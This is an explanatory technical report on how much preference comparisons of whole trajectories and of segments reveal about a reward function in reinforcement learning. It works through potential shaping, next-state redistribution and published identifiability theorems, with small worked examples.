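# What comparisons of trajectories and segments reveal about a reward function over states, actions and transitions

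## What does it mean to identify a reward from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number, the reward, to each step the agent takes. In chess the rule is short: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for everything else. Nobody has a good rule for folding laundry, so researchers use a second program, the reward learner, to infer a reward function from human judgments of behaviour. These judgments are often comparisons, in which a person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one.

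More answers make the inference more precise, but only up to a point. Two different reward functions can give the same answer probabilities for every possible comparison. No amount of comparison data can distinguish them, so the reward is only partially identifiable. How much ambiguity remains depends on what people compare, how their choices depend on reward, and what the reward may be a function of.

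### The decision process

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over start states, a reward function and a discount γ. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

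The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its size, and the return of a run is the sum of its rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, weighted in this way:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

A terminal state is one that the process never leaves and where every reward is 0, so the same formula covers a run that ends, with all rewards after the end set to 0. Some work drops the discount. For example, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses γ = 1 by default, for tasks with terminal states.

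A toy task called the fork illustrates these quantities. The agent starts in state s. Action L takes it to state u, action R takes it to state v, and the only move from either state leads to the end. The discount is γ = 0.5. The first reward function, r, assigns 2 to leaving u and 0 to everything else. Going left therefore gives a reward of 0 on the first step and 2 on the second, for a return of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Going right has a return of 0.

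The value V(s) of a state under some policy is the expected return from that state onward. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and only then follows the policy. An optimal policy makes the value as high as possible in every state, and a star marks the quantities that belong to it: V\*, Q\*. The optimal advantage is the difference between the two,

A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s).

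A\* measures how the return from an action differs from the return from acting optimally. Since V\* is the best available return, A\* is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. In the fork under r, V\*(s) is 1, so A\*(s,L) = 0 and A\*(s,R) = −1, which means turning right loses one unit of return.

The set of optimal policies depends on how "optimal" is defined. A policy can earn the highest expected return from the start and still take suboptimal actions in states it never visits. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exclude such policies by requiring an optimal policy to take only optimal actions in every state.

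### Trajectories, segments and the domain of a reward

A whole trajectory begins in a start state and either continues forever or ends in a terminal state. A segment is a finite stretch of a trajectory and may begin in any state. (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls a segment a "fragment".) The partial return of a segment is the sum of only the rewards inside it, with any discounting starting from the segment's first step.

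Reward functions also differ in their domain, meaning what the reward may depend on. The most general of the three usual choices is the transition reward R(s,a,s′), which may depend on the state, the action and the next state. A state-action reward R(s,a) may depend only on the state and the action, and a state reward R(s) only on the state.

Throughout this report, the agent collects a state reward R(s) on leaving s rather than on entering it, so the transition from s to s′ gives reward R(s). The three domains then nest: a state reward is a state-action reward that does not vary with the action, and a state-action reward is a transition reward that does not vary with the next state. Skalse and colleagues also treat the narrower domains this way. Collecting the reward on entry would break the nesting, because R(s′) depends on the next state, and when transitions are stochastic no function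 of s and a can reproduce it.

Counting a state's reward on leaving or on entry changes which reward functions count as state rewards. Take a second reward function for the fork, r′, which gives 1 for the step from s to u and 0 for everything else. When rewards are counted on leaving, r is a state reward, with R(u) = 2 and zero elsewhere. The reward r′ is not, because leaving s gives 1 by one action and 0 by the other, but it is a state-action reward, since L always leads to u. When rewards are counted on entry, r′ is a state reward, with 1 for entering u, and r is not, because entering the end gives 2 from u and 0 from v.

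A second toy task, a gamble that Knox and colleagues devised, involves chance. The agent makes one choice, and then the task ends. The action "safe" always gives a reward of 0. The action "risk" is equally likely to lead to a win, which gives a positive reward, or a loss, which gives −10. The optimal action is risk if the reward for winning is above 10 and safe if it is below 10. For example, if a win gives 11, the expected reward of risk is (11 − 10)/2 = 0.5.

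The gamble also shows why it is useful to let the reward depend on the next state. Many authors leave the next state out because they can replace any transition reward with its expected value over next states, which depends only on the state and action. In the gamble, this gives risk a reward of 0.5. Skalse and Abate grant that the replacement preserves values and optimal policies, but they point out that it does so for only one set of transition probabilities. If the chance of winning drops to 40 percent, the expected value of the original reward for risk becomes 0.4 × 11 − 0.6 × 10 = −1.6, which makes safe the better action, but the averaged reward for risk is still 0.5.

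### From a difference in score to a choice

People do not answer comparisons with perfect consistency, and the standard model builds the inconsistency in. Give each of two segments σ₁ and σ₂ a score G, here the partial return. The probability that a person prefers σ₁ is

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = exp(βG(σ₁)) / [exp(βG(σ₁)) + exp(βG(σ₂))].

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first term gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(σ₁) − G(σ₂)])). The log-odds of the choice are therefore β times the difference in score, and no other feature of the two segments affects the choice probability. This model is called a Boltzmann comparison, and it also applies to whole trajectories, with the full return as the score.

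β is the inverse temperature (the temperature is 1/β), and it sets how reliably people pick the higher score. In the fork under r, the left-hand trajectory scores one unit more than the right-hand one. People prefer it 73 percent of the time at β = 1, about 95 percent at β = 3, and only slightly more than half the time at β = 0.1. As β grows without limit, the model becomes noiseless and the higher score always wins. Only the product of β and the score appears in the formula, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Knox and colleagues mostly leave the temperature out for that reason. Skalse and colleagues treat β as given, which fixes the scale of the reward that would otherwise be undetermined.

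Statisticians call the formula the Bradley-Terry model, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies it with the binary logit model of choice. The Elo rating system in chess is very similar, since a difference in points likewise corresponds to a probability of winning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) make this comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, whose experiments set the pattern for most later work.

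Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games and showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors who did the judging took three to five seconds over an average pair and worked through several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. An "equal" counted as half a vote for each clip, and the learner discarded the pairs that people could not compare. Earlier work by Wilson and colleagues had assumed that the experimenter could reset the system to any chosen state. Christiano and colleagues did without that, so their two clips generally begin in different states, which, as they admit, makes the answers harder to interpret. (Does someone who prefers a clip like what the agent did in it, or just the position from which it started?)

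Their learner then searched for the reward function that made the recorded answers most probable. Unlike the formula above, it summed rewards without a discount, as if people did not care when within the clip something happened. It also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5 and 95 percent however much the clips' total rewards differ. The reward depended on the agent's observation and action (in the Atari games, on the last four observations). The rewards were only partially identifiable, because the data did not determine their position. Christiano and colleagues remarked on this and shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero before using them.

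The set-up has changed little in nine years. According to *SP3O* (2026), most existing methods still assume that people compare two segments of equal length by their undiscounted partial return. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also uses equal-length segments, with a binary label and a state-action reward, but it includes a discount. Comparisons of whole trajectories are rarer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses them, although they make it harder to work out which steps of a long run earned the preference. It does so because partial return may not be how people judge segments. Knox and colleagues found that partial return predicts human choices between segments less well than regret, the total that a segment's actions lose relative to optimal ones.

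### Ambiguity, and two different goals

Skalse and colleagues provide a framework for stating exactly what comparisons leave undetermined. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate. For Boltzmann comparisons, f(R) is a table of probabilities with one entry for each pair of segments. With unlimited data, every pair recurs so often that the learner comes to know each entry exactly. If the true reward is R\*, a reasonable learner will settle on some R′ with f(R′) = f(R\*), but the data can't distinguish between such rewards. The ambiguity of the data is the set of all such R′.

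Infinitely many rewards can fit the same comparisons, so they are usually described by the transformations that turn one into another. Comparisons determine the reward "up to" a class of transformations if those transformations, and no others, leave the comparison data unchanged. One class, nearly always present and harmless for the task at hand, changes only the rewards of transitions that never happen, such as a jump in the fork from s straight to the end. No trajectory or segment contains such a transition, so its reward can take any value.

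The framework makes two idealisations, both of which Skalse and colleagues list among its limitations. It assumes unlimited data, although real data sets are finite and often small. It also assumes that the learner has the right model of how people choose, although such models are never quite right for human beings. Ambiguity in this sense is therefore a minimum, because it remains even with unlimited data and a correct model.

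Whether the ambiguity does any harm depends on how the learned reward is used. Let g be whatever someone wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). The same test can be used to rank data sources. The exact returns of all trajectories determine all the Boltzmann probabilities, so comparisons of trajectories can never reveal more about the reward than the returns would. In general, if two rewards give the same value of some quantity, they also give the same value of everything computed from it. For a richer kind of feedback, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) likewise first works out which rewards produce the same comparisons and then what can be guaranteed despite that ambiguity.

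"Identifying" a reward can therefore mean recovering the reward function itself or recovering only its optimal policies. For the second goal, a wrong reward is good enough if it makes the same actions optimal. In the fork, a reward function that gives 4 for leaving u differs from r, but L is still the best action. Skalse and Abate, who study rewards inferred from demonstrations, say the choice of goal depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to copy behaviour, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward matches what the demonstrator wanted, but a match is the aim when the purpose is to find out what a person wants.

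Knox and colleagues define identifiability by the second goal. They imagine a data set in which every pair of segments of some fixed length appears infinitely often. A model of choice is identifiable if every reward function that fits these data best has the same set of optimal policies as the true one. This has to hold for every segment length and every task, so a model that fails on a single task is not identifiable, even if it works on many others. Knox and colleagues also make the learner infer the discount along with the reward, whereas Skalse and colleagues treat the discount as known. This makes the definition of Knox and colleagues stricter in one respect, though it is more lenient in another, since only the optimal policies have to match. The two groups can therefore reach conclusions that seem to contradict each other about the same kind of data without either being wrong.

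### Potential shaping and next-state redistribution

Two kinds of change to a reward function turn up again and again in descriptions of ambiguity. The older is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of states, the potential, and replace R(s,a,s′) by

R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Intuitively, the agent receives some reward early, when it reaches a promising state, and has it deducted when it leaves. The two rewards in the fork example are related in exactly this way. With Φ(u) = 2 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the reward for the step from s to u changes from 0 under r to 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1, and the reward for the step out of u changes from 2 to 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. The right-hand branch stays the same, so the result is r′.

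Along a segment, the intermediate shaping terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second, discounted by γ, subtracts it. After n steps, the partial return has changed by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Over an infinite trajectory with γ below 1, the first term goes to zero, leaving a change of −Φ(s₀). The agent's behaviour doesn't affect where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. V\*(s) and Q\*(s,a) both drop by Φ(s), so their difference, the optimal advantage, is unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common overstatement of this result. Single steps around a loop can carry positive shaping rewards, but the cancellation prevents a policy from raising its total return by going round the loop.

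The potential has to be zero at terminal states. Otherwise a run that stopped after n steps would have a leftover term γⁿΦ(end), and where runs can differ in length, this would give the agent a new reason to finish early or late. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) did not include this condition in its original theorem, and later papers added it for tasks that end.

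Next-state redistribution is the newer change, introduced by Skalse and colleagues as S′-redistribution. It alters the rewards for the different states an action may lead to, while keeping the expected reward of each action in each state the same. In the gamble, rewards of 11 for a win and −10 for a loss average 0.5, as do 1 and 0, or 101 and −100. The value of choosing risk is the same in all three cases. Redistribution leaves Q\* unchanged, whereas potential shaping can change it. Redistribution can alter the rewards of transitions that can occur only if the reward depends on the next state and some action has more than one possible outcome. In the fork every action has just one outcome, so redistribution can change only the rewards for steps that never occur.

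Neither change alters which policies are optimal in the learner's original environment. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved something close to a converse for potential shaping, namely that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can alter the optimal policy in some environment. In a single known environment, many more changes leave the optimal policies the same. If a state offers three actions, for example, the worst can become far worse while the other two keep their values. No combination of shaping, redistribution and rescaling produces that change, so a learner could be wrong about the reward in ways these three don't cover and still recommend the right actions.

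## What do comparisons of whole trajectories determine?

Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories determine the difference in return between any two trajectories. From these differences, a learner can work out the reward of every transition the agent can reach, except for at most one free number per state.

### From choices to differences in return

Suppose people prefer trajectory ξ₁ to trajectory ξ₂ with probability p. In a Boltzmann comparison the log-odds of the choice equal β times the difference in return, so the learner can solve for the difference:

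G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂) = (1/β) · log[p / (1 − p)].

In the fork at β = 1, people pick the left-hand run with probability 0.731. The odds are 0.731 to 0.269, or about 2.72, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1. Going left therefore returns one unit more than going right. (This works only because people err at a rate that depends on the difference. Someone who never erred would pick the left-hand run every time, whether it was better by 1 or by 100.)

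Skalse and colleagues have the learner pick any trajectory as a reference and recover all other returns relative to it. The data don't determine the reference's own return, because adding 7 to the return of every trajectory would leave every difference unchanged. The same holds for the Bradley-Terry model whatever people compare. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong a preference is, cites the classical result that the model determines the items' scores up to one additive constant, provided that chains of comparisons link every item to every other. If nobody compared an item from one group with an item from another, each group would have its own constant.

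### The theorem and its proof

Two reward functions R and R′ thus produce the same comparisons exactly when G(ξ) − G′(ξ) is the same constant k for every whole trajectory ξ. Skalse and colleagues turned this condition on returns into a condition on rewards. For a task with finitely many states and a known discount between 0 and 1, they proved that R and R′ agree on all comparisons of whole trajectories if and only if R′ results from R by a combination of two changes:

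1. potential shaping with a potential Φ that has the same value, k, at every start state;
2. any change whatever to the rewards of unreachable transitions.

The first change is called k-initial potential shaping and the second a mask. A transition is unreachable if no trajectory from a start state can contain it. This includes impossible transitions and possible transitions out of states the agent cannot reach.

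If people could report the exact return of each whole trajectory, the same theorem would hold with k = 0. Exact returns would therefore add only the value of k to what comparisons already determine.

One direction of the proof needs only the cancellation of the intermediate shaping terms. Written out in full, the change in return over the first n steps is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

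Potential shaping adds γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) to the return of a run's first n steps. Over a whole run the first term vanishes, leaving −Φ(s₀). If Φ equals k at every initial state, every return changes by −k, so no comparison changes. Changing the rewards of unreachable transitions doesn't affect comparisons either, because those transitions don't occur in any run.

The restriction to finitely many states matters because the leftover term need not vanish if the potential can grow without bound, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out in *Calculus on MDPs*. In their example, the states are the integers, and an agent starts at 0, chooses a direction, and moves one step further in that direction each time. Let Φ(n) be γ⁻ⁿ for positive n and zero otherwise. Shaping then adds γ · γ⁻¹ = 1 to the first step in the positive direction and nothing to any other step, so it changes which direction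 is better. With finitely many states, Φ is bounded, so this can't happen.

The other direction is harder, because someone has to find a suitable Φ knowing only that G(ξ) − G′(ξ) = k for every run from a start state. Take any reachable state s and any run ξ that begins there. The assumption may not apply to ξ directly, since s need not be a start state. But some stretch ζ of n steps leads from a start state to s, and ζ followed by ξ is a whole trajectory with return G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ). Applying the assumption to this longer run gives

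k = G(ζ) − G′(ζ) + γⁿ[G(ξ) − G′(ξ)],

and therefore

G(ξ) − G′(ξ) = [k − G(ζ) + G′(ζ)] / γⁿ.

The right-hand side does not contain ξ, so the difference between the agent's returns under R and R′ from s onward depends only on s, whatever the agent does. We call this difference Φ(s).

This Φ meets both requirements for the potential. It equals k at a start state, because the stretch ζ can be empty there, and it equals zero at a terminal state, because all returns there are zero.

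It remains to show that Φ turns R into R′. Take a reachable transition (s,a,s′) and let any run ξ′ follow it. The return from s is R(s,a,s′) + γG(ξ′) under the first reward function and R′(s,a,s′) + γG′(ξ′) under the second. Subtracting one from the other gives

Φ(s) = R(s,a,s′) − R′(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′),

which rearranges to R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). That is the formula for potential shaping, and it holds for every reachable transition. A mask accounts for the rest.

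Jenner and colleagues give a shorter proof of a closely related result and compare it to physics. Gravity is a conservative force, so the energy it takes to carry a stone up a hill depends on the two end points and not on the path. Similarly, if two reward functions give the same comparisons, the discounted sum of their difference along a whole run depends only on where the run starts. Jenner and colleagues' proof is shorter because they assume this for runs from every state. Skalse and colleagues assume it only for runs from start states, so they need the extra step using ζ to extend it to runs from other states.

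### One start state or several

If a task has a single start state, every potential Φ meets the condition, since k can be the value of Φ at that state. With several start states, Φ must have the same value at all of them, because people also compare trajectories that start in different states.

If some runs of the fork begin in u instead of s, they return 2 under r, which rewards leaving u, and 0 under r′, which rewards moving there. A run that begins in s and turns right returns 0 under both. At β = 1, people with reward r prefer the run from u to this one 88 percent of the time, and people with reward r′ are evenly split. The potential that turns r into r′ is 2 at u and 0 at s, so it is no longer allowed when both are start states. A potential of 2 at both states is still allowed, because it lowers the returns of all three runs by 2 and leaves people's answers unchanged.

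This works only if people compare runs from different start states. If they compared only runs from the same state, each start state would have its own constant, as in the result that *ResponseRank* cites, and r and r′ would again be indistinguishable.

The number of start states can make a large difference to how much remains open. Different potentials always give different reward functions, because Φ(s) is the amount by which returns from s drop. So the ambiguity on reachable transitions contains one free number for each reachable state that isn't terminal, less one for each start state after the first. Picture a grid of 100 squares in which the agent can get from any square to any other, four moves are available on each square, every move has a fixed outcome, and the task never ends. There are 400 rewards to learn. If all runs start in one corner, 100 numbers remain free and the comparisons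 fix the other 300. (Since returns are linear in the rewards, 300 well-chosen pairs of runs would be enough, if people judged each pair often enough to reveal its exact probability.)

If runs can start on any square, Φ must equal k everywhere, so shaping adds the same constant, γk − k, to every reward. The comparisons then determine all 400 rewards up to that constant. An experimenter who can choose where runs begin therefore learns far more about the reward from the same kind of question.

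### The ambiguity in the fork

In the original fork, with s as the only start state, four transitions can occur, and the learner doesn't know the reward of any of them. People can compare only two runs, so the data fix a single contrast:

[R(s→u) + 0.5 R(u→end)] − [R(s→v) + 0.5 R(v→end)] = 1.

Four unknowns and one equation leave three free numbers, and these are the potentials of s, u and v. Starting from r, every reward function that fits the data has the form

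- R(s→u) = 0.5Φ(u) − Φ(s)
- R(s→v) = 0.5Φ(v) − Φ(s)
- R(u→end) = 2 − Φ(u)
- R(v→end) = −Φ(v)

for some choice of the three. The table shows r, r′ and a stranger member of the family, r″.

| | r | r′ | r″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(s), Φ(u), Φ(v) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 4, −10 |
| Reward for s→u | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for s→v | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Reward for u→end | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Reward for v→end | 0 | 0 | 10 |
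| Return of going left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Return of going right | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability of choosing left (β = 1) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

r″ puts by far its largest reward on the right-hand branch and penalizes leaving u, the only step that r rewards. No comparison of whole trajectories could show that either assignment is wrong.

A learner has to choose one member of the family, and Jenner and colleagues propose a rule for doing so. If all transitions have equal weight, the rule selects the reward function with the smallest sum of squares. In the fork, with the potential at the end held at zero, this gives 0.4 for turning left and 0.2 for leaving u, and −0.4 and −0.2 for the corresponding steps on the right. The rule makes learned rewards easier to compare, since every member of a family has the same representative. But the choice is only a convention, because the rule spreads the one-unit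 advantage of the left over all four steps regardless of what the person cares about.

The family is large, but many changes to the reward fall outside it. Adding 1 to every reward in the fork stays within it, because both runs last two steps and both returns rise by 1.5. If turning right ended the task at once, the same shift would raise the left-hand return by 1.5 but the right-hand return by only 1. People would then choose left 82 percent of the time instead of 73, so the learner could detect the shift.

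Next-state redistribution generally falls outside the family too. In the gamble, the task ends after one choice, so shaping can only subtract the same k from all three rewards. The comparisons therefore show that a win is worth 11 more than playing safe and a loss 10 less. Rewards of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss would have the same expected value, but people would answer differently because they judge the gamble after seeing the outcome. Skalse and colleagues note that returns and Q-values complement each other. A learner that knew the Q-values exactly would face no ambiguity from shaping, but it could not detect redistribution.

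### Known behaviour, unknown timing

This ambiguity does no harm when choosing what to do in the same task. Every policy's expected return drops by the same k, so the ranking of all policies stays the same, not just the optimal policy. This is useful in practice because, as Skalse and colleagues remark, training often fails to find an optimal policy, and then it matters how the learned reward ranks the others. The gaps between policies also stay the same. Turning right lowers the return by exactly one unit under r, r′ and r″, so the comparisons determine how bad a mistake is as well as which action is the mistake.

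The guarantee covers only states that the agent can reach from the start states used in training, since a mask can make any action look best elsewhere. It also requires the agent to use the same discount as the learner. If an agent optimised r″ with a discount of 0.9 instead of 0.5, it would turn right, because going left would return 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and going right would return −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3. The agent must also plan to the end of the run. An agent that considered only the next reward would be indifferent at s under r but go left under r′. With Φ(v) = 10 and the other potentials at zero, it would collect 5 for turning right and then lose 10 on leaving v.

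Even agents that eventually behave optimally may learn at different speeds under different reward functions in the family. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the original rewards but starts with Q-values based on the potential. Choosing a reward function from the family therefore affects such a learner much as choosing its first guess about how good each action is would, and learning takes longer when that guess is bad.

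Comparisons of whole runs don't determine when the reward is earned. In the fork, someone who cares about reaching u and someone who cares about the step out of u would give the same answers, because every run that reaches u also takes that step. In his doctoral thesis (2025), Skalse suggests thinking of Φ(s) as credit assigned to the state s, which is then subtracted from the total reward of every run that starts there. Comparing whole runs doesn't reveal how much credit each state gets, so a reward learned this way is a poor guide to which steps a person values, even when it leads to exactly the behaviour that person wants. To tell r from r′, people would have to judge part of a run by itself, such as the step from s to u without the step that follows.

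## What do short segments add, and what does equal length take away?

Segments let people judge one step of a run by itself. Suppose people compare two clips from the fork, one of the step out of u and one of the step from s to u. Under r the step out of u is worth 2 and the step from s to u is worth 0, so at β = 1 people choose the step out of u with probability 0.881. Under r′ the values are 0 and 1, and the probability falls to 0.269. Under r″ it is 0.047. With enough answers, we can use this one question to distinguish three reward functions that produce identical comparisons of whole runs.

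If people compare segments of every length, their comparisons fully determine the reward for every transition that can occur. In nearly all real data sets, though, both segments in a pair have the same length. This usually leaves one number in the reward function unknown, and in some tasks that number determines whether the agent should finish or avoid finishing.

### Segments of every length

Skalse and colleagues proved that Boltzmann comparisons of segments of all lengths determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Only the rewards of impossible transitions stay open. The theorem even covers states that the agent cannot reach from a start state, because a segment may begin anywhere. (A learner that cuts its segments out of the agent's own runs will never see those states.)

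The proof is short and relies on the empty segment, which consists of a single state and no steps. Its partial return is 0. Compare it with the one-step segment (s,a,s′), whose partial return is R(s,a,s′). If people prefer the step with probability P, converting P into a difference in return, as with whole trajectories, gives

R(s,a,s′) = (1/β) · log[P / (1 − P)].

The empty segment has a total reward of zero, so the learner can determine each step's reward from one comparison with the empty segment. In the fork, people with reward r prefer leaving u to the empty segment 88 percent of the time, and they are evenly split between the empty segment and the step from s to u. Comparisons between two steps cannot determine each step's reward because they do not fix the zero point of the scale.

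Skalse and colleagues note that the result depends on allowing such flexible comparisons. In practice nobody shows people an empty segment. It would be a still picture next to a moving clip, and it isn't obvious what a preference for the still picture would mean.

### Segments of one length

Christiano and colleagues used clips of 25 time steps for the Atari games and 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task, for the simulated robots. Knox and colleagues used three-step segments in most of their experiments. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues again assume that the two segments in a pair are equally long.

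Skalse and colleagues left the effect of a minimum or maximum segment length to future work. For a single fixed length, a little algebra is enough to work out the effect. The derivation below was done for this report and is not a published theorem.

Let R and R′ be two reward functions that give the same comparisons of all segments with n steps, and let d(x) be their difference, R(x) − R′(x), on a transition x. As with whole trajectories, the comparisons agree exactly when the two partial returns differ by the same constant c on every segment:

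d(x₀) + γd(x₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹d(xₙ₋₁) = c.

Now take n + 1 steps in a row, from x₀ to xₙ. This stretch contains two segments of length n, one starting at x₀ and the other at x₁. Multiply the equation for the later segment by γ and subtract it from the equation for the earlier one. All the terms in the middle cancel, which leaves

d(x₀) = c(1 − γ) + γⁿd(xₙ).

Suppose that γ is below 1, that there are finitely many transitions, and that the task has no terminal states, so that n more steps can always follow. Let k be the number that solves k = c(1 − γ) + γⁿk. Subtracting this from the equation above gives

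d(x₀) − k = γⁿ[d(xₙ) − k].

If d differed from k on some transition, then n steps after the transition where d is furthest from k, it would have to be even further away, because γⁿ is less than 1. This is impossible, so d equals k on every transition. Conversely, adding k to every reward changes the partial returns of all n-step segments by the same amount, so no comparison changes. The comparisons therefore determine the reward up to a constant shift, except on transitions that never happen.

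In the endless grid of 100 squares, comparisons of equal-length segments determine 399 of the reward function's 400 degrees of freedom, while comparisons of whole runs from one corner determine 300. Segments determine more because they can start anywhere. Potential shaping changes a partial return by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and when people compare segments with many different starts and ends, this change affects their answers unless Φ is constant.

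The argument works only if n more steps can follow, so it can fail near the end of a task. In the fork, only two segments have two steps, and both are whole runs, so three numbers stay free just as before. But in many tasks with a goal, the agent can also wander forever, and then the conclusion still holds. Applying the last equation repeatedly shows that d equals k on every step after which the agent can keep going. The step into the goal can be the last in a segment whose first n − 1 steps are all of this kind. Since d equals k on those steps and sums to c over the segment, it must equal k on the final step too.

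### Undiscounted segments

With γ = 1, as in most existing methods, the equation becomes d(x₀) = d(xₙ), so the difference between the two rewards only has to repeat every n steps and need not be constant.

The smallest example is a cycle of two states, A and B, with segments of two steps. Adding 1 to the reward for going from A to B and subtracting 1 from the reward for going back changes no partial return, because every two-step segment contains one step of each kind. In fact, comparing segments in this cycle reveals nothing about the reward, because the two possible segments contain the same two steps and always tie.

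Less trivial tasks can have the same problem. On a chessboard where the agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step, it leaves black and white squares in turn. Suppose the reward goes up by 5 for every step off a black square and down by 5 for every step off a white one. Any segment with an even number of steps contains equally many of both, so its partial return stays the same. If the task never ends, the change is harmless because it is potential shaping, with a potential of 5 on white squares and 0 on black ones.

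If one exit is on a white square and another is on a black square, a run from a black square to the white exit contains one more step off black than off white, so its return rises by 5. The return of a run from a black square to the black exit stays the same. A learner could therefore fit every comparison perfectly and still send the agent to the wrong exit. Segments with an odd number of steps would reveal the mistake, as would a discount, in theory. With γ = 0.99, two-step segments and a change of 1 instead of 5, segments that begin on black gain 0.01 and segments that begin on white lose 0.01. If people were equally likely to choose either segment before the change, at β = 1 they now choose the one that begins on black 50.5 percent of the time. It would take about 40,000 answers to put that rate two standard errors from 50 percent.

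### When a constant shift matters

Adding a constant k to every reward doesn't change how runs rank by return if they all last equally long. Over an endless run, it adds k/(1 − γ) to the return whatever the agent does. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) equates this shift with potential shaping that uses the constant potential k/(γ − 1). Like other shaping, the shift can still affect how fast an agent learns.

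Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the agent can influence how long the run lasts. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If the learner adds 2 to every reward, each step gives 1 instead, and the best policy is never to reach the goal. With a discount of 0.9, walking to a goal three steps away originally returns −2.71 and wandering forever returns −10. After the shift, the returns are 2.71 and 10.

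People's answers about segments of equal length are the same in both cases, so even with unlimited data the learner cannot work out whether the agent should reach the goal or stay away from it. Knox and colleagues use the term "variable-horizon" for tasks like this one, where runs from the same state can differ in length. They report that the problem showed up dramatically in their experiments.

The link with potential shaping doesn't protect the optimal policy here because a constant shift corresponds to a constant potential, while a valid potential has to be 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.9 and a shift of 2, the constant potential is −20, so proper shaping would add 20 to the last step rather than 2. That would make up for all the later bonuses that the agent forgoes by stopping. A constant shift adds only 2, so the agent has a reason to keep going.

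### Steps after the end

The learner can remove the shift if people also compare segments that run past the end of the task. A run that ends after two steps becomes a three-step segment if we add a step in which the agent stays in the terminal state and gets a reward of 0. Knox and colleagues call these early-terminating segments.

The equal-length derivation also applies to steps in a terminal state. Their reward is 0 under both R and R′, so d is 0 there. With γ below 1, d must be the same constant on all transitions, so that constant is now 0. Without a discount, d(x₀) = d(xₙ) = d(x₂ₙ) and so on, and if the run can end, one of these transitions comes after the end, where d is 0. So d is 0 on every step from which the agent can still reach the end, which also removes the chessboard ambiguity.

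Knox and colleagues built such segments from ones that ended in a terminal state. They removed the first one or two steps, added the same number of empty steps at the end, and paired the result with the original. In the grid world with a reward of −1 per step, a three-step walk to the goal has a partial return of −3, and the version that starts one step closer has −2. (Any reward for reaching the goal occurs in both and cancels.) At β = 1, people choose the shorter walk 73 percent of the time. If the reward were +1 per step, they would choose it only 27 percent of the time.

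They had this idea before they fully understood the identifiability problem. In their first round of data collection, both segments in a pair always had the same number of steps before the end. They suspected that such pairs couldn't show whether an extra step was good or bad, so they added pairs that could. They later found that learning from partial return fails badly without the added pairs.

A few padded segments may not be enough if the task is very short. In the fork, every two-step segment reaches the end, but the number of real steps differs between segments, so a change in the rewards can shift all their partial returns equally, and comparisons cannot detect it. For example, adding 1 to each step out of u or v and 0.5 to each step out of s raises all four padded partial returns by 1. Including a segment in which the agent stays at the end for two steps rules out such a shift, because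 that segment's partial return is 0 under any reward function. It plays the same role as the empty segment in the proof by Skalse and colleagues. The table shows how many degrees of freedom remain in the fork if the discount is known.

| What people compare in the fork | Free numbers among the four rewards |
|---|---|
| The two whole runs | 3 |
| One-step segments | 1 |
| Two-step segments from s, u and v, padded where necessary | 1 |
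| The same, plus a segment spent entirely at the end | 0 |
| Segments of every length | 0 |

An experimenter could also mix lengths without padding. A shift of k adds k to a one-step segment and k + γk to a two-step segment, so it changes people's answers when they compare the two. These comparisons, together with comparisons among the one-step segments, determine every reward. Using the empty segment makes the proof very short, but the theorem holds without it.

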